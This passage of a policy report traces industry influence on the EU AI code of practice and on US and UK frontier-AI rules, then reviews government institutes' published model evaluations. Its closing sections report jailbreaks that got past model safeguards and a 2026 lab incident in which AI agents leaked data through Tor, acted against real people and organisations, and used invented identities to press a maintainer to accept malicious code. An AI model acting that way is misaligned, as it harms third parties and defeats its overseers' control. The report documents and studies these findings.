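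The wording on whistleblower protection changed more than the substance. The December draft restated the main duties of an EU directive on whistleblowers and suggested indicators such as anonymous reporting channels. Some participants feared that paraphrasing the law would create ambiguity. The March draft replaced the paraphrase with a promise not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the AI Office. This promise also covered companies too small for the directive. The final text mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The directive applies regardless of what the code contains, so workers at the smallest companies lost the most from this last change.

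The chairs weakened the copyright commitments most. Under the December draft, a company that acquired a dataset from someone else had to seek assurances that the data was lawful and check whether those assurances were plausible. Without good assurances, it had to inspect random samples. The March draft required only reasonable efforts to find out whether the data had come from crawlers that obeyed robots.txt, a file in which website owners state what automated programs may collect. The final text drops this requirement. But it requires technical safeguards to prevent a model from producing infringing copies, where the March draft required only "reasonable efforts". The March draft also made the ban on crawlers getting around paywalls explicit.

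In March the chairs also removed all the key performance indicators, which were measurable targets such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. Some participants had read these targets as compulsory, which the chairs said they had never intended. After complaints about paperwork, mainly from providers, the chairs dropped a check on whether companies had followed their own safety frameworks, and changed the regular review of those frameworks from every six months to every year. These changes make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company is keeping its promises, even where the promises stayed the same.

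### The investigation into privileged access

On 30 April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation into the drafting. *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers, including some that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. It found that 15 US companies made up nearly half of those reportedly invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources said these organisations never received the promised minutes.

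These organisations attended the working groups and plenary sessions but had little chance to speak. They submitted questions through an online platform, where others could vote for them, and reacted to speakers with emojis. The AI Office normally took up the ten most popular questions, though sources complained that it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the March draft. One participant said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible by then. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers.

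The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesman, Regnier, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the drafts, which list provider workshops as part of the process. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Office to include civil society at all. Separate meetings with the companies that must carry out a rule are not improper in themselves, since those companies know what is feasible, but the late workshop for civil society is harder to defend.

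The investigators' best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the March draft made that change. This doesn't show that the chairs acted because of the request, since they had their own legal reason for the change and many other participants to listen to.

The drafters' notes are stronger evidence on some other points. In them, the drafters attribute the looser disclosure rules to provider feedback. They also explain that companies could submit their safety reports at release rather than before it because providers worried about advance approval. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture has two parts, industry influence and harm to the public. The notes are evidence of industry influence but leave open whether the result harmed the public.

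The March draft weakened one of the copyright rules, but by less than the investigation suggests. Companies still had to ban copyright-infringing uses of their models in their terms, with a new exception for open-source models. The draft also included "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. The investigation describes these as replacing the ban, but they replaced a stronger promise to make best efforts to stop models from memorising protected works.

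The two groups also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Wavestone had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services, and the Centre for European Policy Studies' paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. In June 2025 the groups complained about Wavestone and Intellera to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints against EU institutions, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

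Insiders told the investigators that the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could have made an objection look marginal, but the investigation gives no example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be politically problematic.

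Complaints about access continued after the investigation. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access in the last stage of drafting. By then the chairs were working on the final text in private, with no further public draft, so the changes between March and July are the hardest to trace to anyone's request.

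### Diluted or still demanding?

Several legislators who had negotiated the AI Act thought the drafts undermined it. In March 2025, a group including Brando Benifei, who had steered the law through Parliament, wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen of their "grave concern", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that their main objection was that the assessment of several systemic risks had become "entirely voluntary". Reporters Without Borders, which had wanted protection against AI-generated disinformation, left the talks in protest at industry's influence.

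Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), go further and describe the code as diluted "at each stage" until protections for human rights were optional. The drafts support the complaint about human rights, but incident reporting became stricter in both March and July, so the code was not diluted at every stage. The code got worse on discrimination and unpaid use of creative work, while on cyberattacks and loss of control over AI the March draft was more exact than its predecessor and, in places, stricter. The overall verdict therefore depends on which harms one cares about most.

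The industry's reaction suggests that the final text still placed some real demands on companies. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, particularly the copyright rules.

Meta's refusal to sign does not reliably show how strict the code was. Its chief lobbyist had threatened not to sign before the March draft came out, so refusal was already a bargaining position. The company may also have expected the Trump administration to take its side, since the US Mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter attacking the code. And a rule can burden companies without being well designed to protect the public. xAI's choice is more informative because the company accepted the safety rules but refused the copyright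 rules, even though the chairs had already cut back the copyright rules. An anonymous participant in the drafting also told the investigators that resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" the resistance on copyright.

Other companies' willingness to sign is also ambiguous. Virkkunen recommended the final code to developers as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Critics could take this as an admission that the code suited industry, but she was also promoting a voluntary code, which promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that proved compliance in other ways would have.

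### Industry pressure on academic drafters

The chairs who drafted the code came from universities, yet they weakened its provisions on public disclosure and copyright and moved discrimination off the mandatory list. Industry therefore obtained concessions without having its own people among the drafters. This counts against the idea that officials are lenient because they share an industry's outlook, since drafters from universities should then have been less willing to give way.

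Oliver, one of the chairs with an industry background, signed the March notes on transparency with Rishi Bommasani. The notes on copyright, where the code was weakened most, came from two law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard. The chairs' former employers are therefore a poor predictor of where the largest retreat took place. This comparison is crude, because the chairs discussed the drafts together and the notes don't show who proposed which change. Copyright was also where companies had the most money at stake.

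The code's voluntary status explains more of the changes than the drafters' careers do. The chairs needed the largest developers to sign, and Meta and Google had both hinted that they might not. A civil society representative told the investigators that without those signatures the code would be "a joke". This gave developers leverage over any drafter. The chairs also could not easily ask for more than the AI Act did, and in several notes they gave this as their reason for cutting a measure. The Commission, which oversaw the chairs, wanted to be seen as friendly to innovation, and Virkkunen had promised in February 2025 that the code would not create "any extra burden".

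The stricter changes are relevant to the expertise account because they show that precise rules did not require a team recruited mainly from frontier developers. Academics and policy researchers wrote the tight deadlines for incident reports and the detailed test for exemption from outside evaluation. But some of the chairs had industry experience, and providers advised them throughout. The process shows that companies can supply technical detail from outside the drafting team, though they also raise objections when they do.

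### Signatories and the Digital Omnibus

The day after the code's publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI were still undecided about signing, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed within weeks, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed. xAI signed only part of the code, and Meta was the only one of the five best-known Western frontier developers to reject it entirely. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, approved the code in August 2025.

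By late 2026, signing the code made less difference in one respect, because the AI Office could now enforce the Act against both signatories and companies that had refused to sign. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, whether or not their providers signed.

The final code may also fall short of the AI Act, which it is supposed to implement. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to excuse companies in some circumstances from the Act's requirement to record how much energy their models use. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole. If the complaint is right, this narrow view of the Commission's role would make the fault hard to correct. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes the inquiry that followed in 2026,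 which also asked how the Commission would decide whether to give the code general validity across the EU.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws, which raised a larger fear that the EU was retreating from regulation. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to "simplify" tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) warned that the package, backed by powerful corporations, would weaken the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compared the proposals with the positions of technology companies and their associations to show the industry's influence.

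The Commission's main proposal for easing the AI Act was to delay the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. It kept the core duties for general-purpose models and did not delay their enforcement. One proposal would even have extended the AI Office's authority, by putting it in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Frontier developers stood to gain more from the proposed changes to data protection law, which would have made it easier to justify training models on personal data.

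## What rules the US and UK governments adopted

The EU's code of practice had a binding law behind it, but in December 2026 neither the United States nor Britain yet had a national law on frontier AI safety. Both governments relied on developers' promises and older laws, and American presidents also issued executive orders. The US and UK institutes had no authority over these choices, so if people with industry backgrounds influenced the rules, they did so mainly as advisers to politicians or from inside the companies.

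### Promises and a reporting duty under Biden

In July 2023 President Biden and seven companies announced a set of safety promises at the White House. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to guard model weights against theft, and to publish reports on what their models could do. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the promises involved third-party oversight, but the text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The text also set no penalty for companies that broke their promises.

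Each company had to agree to the text, so each had a say in how strict it was. Some of the officials involved also had industry ties. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, among the officials who convened a second group of companies that September. Zients had sat on the board of Facebook (now Meta), one of the signatories, from 2018 to 2020. This is not evidence that he softened the terms, and the companies had little need of an ally in government to keep them mild, since they were free to refuse.

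Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 legally required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

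The general threshold was ten times the EU AI Act's and probably higher than the computing used for any model then on sale. The duty was binding, but at first it therefore applied to few companies, if any, and it did not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model. Most of the order instructed federal agencies. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws, classifies it as applying primarily to government. Agencies finished all the tasks due within 270 days on schedule, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), which also announced Apple as the sixteenth company to make the voluntary commitments. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

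Elizabeth Kelly, who later became the US institute's first director and had not worked for an AI developer, helped shape the order's domestic policies. The order's link to industry money was indirect. Politico reported in December 2023 that staff at RAND, a research organisation, had helped draft the order, including the reporting duty. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder had invested in Anthropic. If this counts as industry influence, it made the rule stricter, though critics suspected that strict rules would suit the companies already in the lead.

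### Revocation and the campaign against state laws

President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting duty, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who kept many AI-linked investments while in government, started as the president's AI adviser at about the same time. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, five months before Trump chose Sacks, so the revocation is poor evidence of what Sacks did in office. His influence may have begun before his appointment, since he hosted a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024.

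The campaign against state AI laws is better evidence. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to drop it. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he also told Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the former Scale AI executive, to draft a legislative proposal to override such laws.

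Two officials with industry backgrounds thus had a formal role in trying to reduce the rules developers faced. Others in the White House shared this aim. According to Axios, the economic aide Ryan Baasch worked with Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another former venture capitalist, to influence Congress and push for federal law to override state laws. In early June 2026, after Sacks had left his post, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) quoted him as calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" and complaining of "bureaucratic hurdles" from state legislatures. This fits the loyalty account, but it would also fit a president choosing advisers who already agreed with him.

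California and New York passed the kind of law that the campaign opposed. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order. Developers that exceed it and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed a version with maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated changes before signing.

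People with industry backgrounds helped shape both laws. SB 53 drew on a report whose three lead authors included Fei-Fei Li, a former chief scientist at Google Cloud, and Jennifer Chayes, who had spent two decades at Microsoft. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the state assembly, had worked for the data company Palantir. Yet both laws were binding, which does not fit well with a simple version of the loyalty account. Biden's officials had needed each developer's signature in 2023, but the state laws did not depend on developers' agreement.

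### The June 2026 order on access before release

After Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about AI-assisted hacking, the Trump administration took up testing again. It prepared an order in late May 2026 and invited AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed the ceremony, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

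The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, based on a classified test of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

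Several of these terms are weaker than they appear. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply. The label covers only hacking, so a model with dangerous capabilities in biology but modest ones in hacking would fall outside it. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

The framework only loosely resembles the requirement that Trump had revoked, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the two closely. Biden's order required companies to report on their training and tests but gave the government no period in which to examine the model. Trump's order provides such a period but lets companies decline. The 2026 order could therefore produce better evidence about a model if its developer is willing, and none if the developer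 is unwilling.

An earlier draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days. TechTarget reports the cut to 30 days and quotes the head of the Business Software Alliance, which represents large software and AI companies, welcoming the voluntary approach. The quote shows that industry liked the result, but it doesn't show that industry caused the change. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, describes the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross but does not identify who shortened the window. Krishnan was still in the White House and Kratsios had a right to be consulted, so people with industry backgrounds could have asked for the cut, but evidence that they did is missing.

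The US institute had little say. The order gives NIST, the institute's parent agency, a consulting role and puts security agencies and the Treasury in charge. Some officials complained that a new group would duplicate the institute's work.

The framework is hard to assess because the government has kept it private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House in early August to settle how the government would treat frontier models. Smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Under Stigler's theory of capture, they have reason to worry because their largest competitors attended the meeting.

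The administration could also be strict without a general rule. In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the dispute led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime", which the order signed that month did not authorise. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also sells its own models, had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent. Its complaint may have contributed to Anthropic's harsh treatment.

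### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, but neither company signed.

The accord asks developers for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

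- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

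The accord covers more kinds of risk than the June order. It also requires every signatory to have an outside auditor, which fills part of the gap that O'Brien and Miller found in the 2023 commitments. But it has no penalties and originally had no dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says it makes industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of safety failures. The accord's text allows that laws might eventually make sense. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

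The accord is the best-documented case of industry influence on an American instrument. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reported that the conversation was with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. People familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped to shape the text. Zuckerberg therefore wrote the first version of the American alternative to the EU's code, which Meta alone among leading Western developers had rejected entirely. He did so as a serving chief executive, without relying on a former colleague in government.

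In November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor compliance, ABC News reported. On 3 December officials met the signatories, with SpaceX now in xAI's place, and the White House published deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January.

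The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its promise, but each company hires its own auditor, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring is a month before the deadline for the standards, so an auditor may start work with little to check against. Companies still face no penalty for missing either date.

The task force led by Jay Clayton agreed the dates with the companies. Two of the vice-chairs at the meeting had worked in the technology business, Scott Kupor as a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's former firm, and Emil Michael as a senior executive at Uber. Kratsios also attended. These officials helped make the accord slightly stricter than the version Zuckerberg had circulated. The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force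 gets to work*). Sacks is a member of that council, so he may influence later rules.

### Britain's postponed law

The British government decided against new AI legislation in March 2023. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, asked existing regulators to apply broad principles such as safety and fairness in their own fields. The UK institute's staff could not have influenced this decision, because neither the institute nor the taskforce that preceded it existed yet. Ian Hogarth argued publicly in April for slowing the race to build more powerful AI, and became the taskforce's chair in June. Sunak nevertheless declined to "rush to regulate" when he hosted the Bletchley summit in November.

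Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but did not name a bill, and none followed. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying legislation to stay in line with the Trump administration. By June they had put the plan off for at least another year in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

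One adviser with an industry background, the technology investor Matt Clifford, did take a public position. He had helped set up the taskforce, and he wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the government published in January 2025. The plan described Britain's light approach to regulation as a strength to preserve. Ministers accepted its recommendations, but they also had their own reasons to delay, including economic growth and relations with Washington, so it is uncertain how much Clifford influenced the decision.

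By autumn 2026, a run of AI security incidents had made the UK government's earlier position harder to defend. In September, a government spokesperson conceded that the existing framework might not always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers still could not agree how far new rules should go or which risks they should address.

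That month the government did propose some binding powers, in a late amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refused. The clause was potentially stricter than anything the US federal government had adopted. But it would apply to developers as suppliers to critical services, which could include a developer whose model an energy company relied on. Smith objected that Parliament would have only about a day to examine the clause.

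A committee of MPs from three parties wanted the government to go much further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports and halt a release. The committee praised the institute but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

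On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law and said that testing before release should not become a legal duty. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his main worry was that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models. More than two years after the promise of 2024, there was still no dedicated bill.

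Reynolds's worry has some basis. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain therefore loses some access even without a frontier AI law. The EU's figure is only four percentage points higher despite the AI Act, and the EU's other technology laws may explain part of the difference. A British law might reduce access further, but these figures do not suggest that the country would lose it entirely.

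Constantin notes that officials also feared a new regulator could cause the UK institute to lose its early access to American models. The institute's dependence on developers' goodwill had become an argument against giving anyone legal powers over them. That argument would be just as strong if all the institute's staff had come from universities.

### The instruments compared

The table scores each instrument from 0 to 2 on the five parts of stringency. Binding force scores 0 if the instrument is voluntary and 2 if it is legally binding. Coverage scores 1 if the instrument reaches only some frontier developers or one area of risk, and 2 if it reaches nearly all of them. Demands score 1 if the instrument requires disclosure, testing or internal procedures, and 2 if it limits what a company may release. Checking scores 1 if the company hires an auditor or an agency reads its reports, and 2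 if an agency can examine the model. Penalties score 1 if they are small relative to a large developer's revenue, and 2 if they could seriously hurt the developer.

| Instrument | Binding | Coverage | Demands | Checking | Penalty | Industry background among those who shaped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commitments, July 2023 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Companies consented to the text; Zients had been on Facebook's board |
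| US reporting duty, October 2023 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Indirect, through RAND's funding |
| US revocation, January 2025 | Ended the duty | – | – | – | – | Sacks possible, but the promise came before his appointment |
| US order against state laws, December 2025 | No duties for developers | – | – | – | – | Sacks and Kratsios had a formal role |
| US order on access, June 2026 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Krishnan and Kratsios had the opportunity; no documented effect |
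| US accord, September 2026, with December dates | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Zuckerberg drafted it; Huang helped |
| UK reliance on existing law, since 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Clifford advised keeping a light approach in 2025 |
| UK cyber clause, as proposed in October 2026 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 | None documented |
| California's SB 53 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Li and Chayes, through their report |
| New York's RAISE Act | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Bores |

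People with industry backgrounds helped to shape both binding and voluntary instruments. None of the binding ones needed the developers' consent. Those that needed companies' signatures, as in 2023 and 2026, had no penalties, whoever represented the government.

The scores for binding force follow from the legal texts, but several others are judgments. Biden's reporting duty gets 2 for coverage because it would have covered every developer that crossed the threshold, though 0 would be defensible for the day he signed it. The June 2026 order gets 2 for checking because government experts can examine the model, but only if its developer agrees. The zeros for Britain leave out data protection, product safety and other general laws that apply to AI companies. The cyber clause's penalty score depends on how severely ministers would use their discretion. Adding up the rows would be misleading because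 it would treat an extra point for coverage as equal to the difference between a promise and a law.

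## Whether oversight bodies publicly criticized or acted against developers

The UK and US institutes could not set rules for developers, but both tested developers' models and could publish their findings. Their reports are therefore better evidence of how they treated developers than their countries' laws are. But a government department can withhold a report, and a developer that dislikes one can refuse the next test.

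### Fourteen reports on named models

The UK institute (UK AISI) has a dated list of its posts, including nine between February 2024 and October 2026 that name the tested model in their title or summary. An incident report from August 2026 also names two models in its text. The US institute published at least seven reports on named models in the same period. Counting the three joint reports once, the total is fourteen. The last column of the table is a judgment of how badly each report reflected on the developer.

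| Published | Institute | Model and developer | Main subject or finding | Unfavourable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Joint | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Safeguards gave way to publicly known tricks | Partly |
| December 2024 | Joint | o1 (OpenAI) | Similar to earlier models, but better at cryptography tasks | No |
| September 2025 | US | Three DeepSeek models | Less capable than US models and far easier to misuse | Strongly |
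| November 2025 | UK | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Tests for behaviour against developers' intentions | Unclear |
| December 2025 | US | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Best Chinese model at release, but behind US models | Partly |
| April 2026 | UK | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | First model to complete a simulated attack on a company | No |
| Spring 2026 | UK | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Second model to complete such an attack | No |
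| May 2026 | US | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind US models, but cheap to run | Partly |
| July 2026 | US | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Mixed results on safeguards | Partly |
| July 2026 | UK | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Four to seven months behind in hacking ability | No |
| July 2026 | Joint | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Behind in hacking ability, with weak safeguards | Partly |
| August 2026 | UK | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Acted against real people and organisations during a test | Strongly |
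| September 2026 | UK | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Attacked more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models | Strongly |
| October 2026 | UK | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Causes of its behaviour in the August report | Strongly |

Before August 2026, the UK institute's reports on American models mostly measured what the models could do. A developer may not mind such a report, since a finding that a model can carry out a cyberattack also confirms that it is powerful. The three harshest reports on American developers all came later and concerned models that did things nobody had asked them to do.

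No title or summary on the UK list names a model from Google, Meta or xAI. This is only weak evidence that UK AISI spared those companies, because some posts have general titles, such as one on seven language models in simulated attacks. The Star also reported that the institute had found safety gaps in Google's Gemini. Loyalty to former employers explains the pattern only in part, because the institute's technical leaders came from both DeepMind and OpenAI, yet four of its ten reports cover OpenAI's models. Differences in access might explain the gap, but the institute announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind in late 2025 that includes shared data and joint publications.

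The UK institute doesn't say in its reports on Mythos Preview and the August incident whether the developers could read or change the text before publication. It would be normal for developers to check the text for factual errors or trade secrets, but giving them a veto would undermine the whole series of reports. There is no sign that either institute's tests delayed a release.

Published reports cover only a small part of the testing. The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but only five of its reports in the table had appeared by then. If each report covers one evaluation, that is about one in eight. A model without a published report may therefore still have been tested.

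### The joint tests of 2024 and the work on safeguards in 2025

The two institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release but published the results only afterwards. Until then, people using the models had to rely on what the companies told them. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, and the joint report appeared on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and that report followed on 18 December.

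The institutes tested both Claude and o1 on biology, hacking and software development. They also tried publicly available jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, on Claude, and most worked. They added that other companies' models had the same weakness, which was accurate but softened the criticism. They found o1 roughly as capable as the models they compared it with, except on hacking exercises that involved cryptography. Neither report recommended for or against release.

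In 2025 the institutes put more effort into attacking safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises the accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI published that year. The companies supplied documents, internal tools and non-public versions of their models. Both institutes attacked successive versions of the filters that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found several kinds of weakness, including ways to defeat the filters across many topics at once. Anthropic repaired individual faults and also changed the system's design.

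The US institute found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its users. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken over a session and impersonated the user. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its products, filters and policy enforcement in response.

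These were serious faults in products from two of the institutes' closest partners, so the staff were clearly willing to look for problems. But the public learned about the faults largely from the companies, which had an incentive to publicize the ones they had fixed. On 13 September 2025, UK AISI published its own account of the work. In February 2026 it also published an automated technique for breaking what it called the best defended systems, though the summary doesn't name them.

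### The UK institute's reports in 2026

UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* six days after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

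The institute could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and an attacker faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. It ended with advice for organisations that might be attacked, but gave none to Anthropic. A later UK AISI post reported that a newer version of the model had completed a second simulation, which the first version had failed to complete.

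The report on GPT-5.5 was similar. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* relays the institute's view that cyber attack abilities are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in AI, which puts little blame on any one company. The institute's red team was tougher in private. According to The Star, the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, then told the company how it had done so.

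Some of the institute's findings were favorable to developers. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed cases.

The tone changed after an accident in the institute's own laboratory. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that AI agents in a hacking exercise had been acting against real people and organisations. One agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of harm, but wrote that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided.

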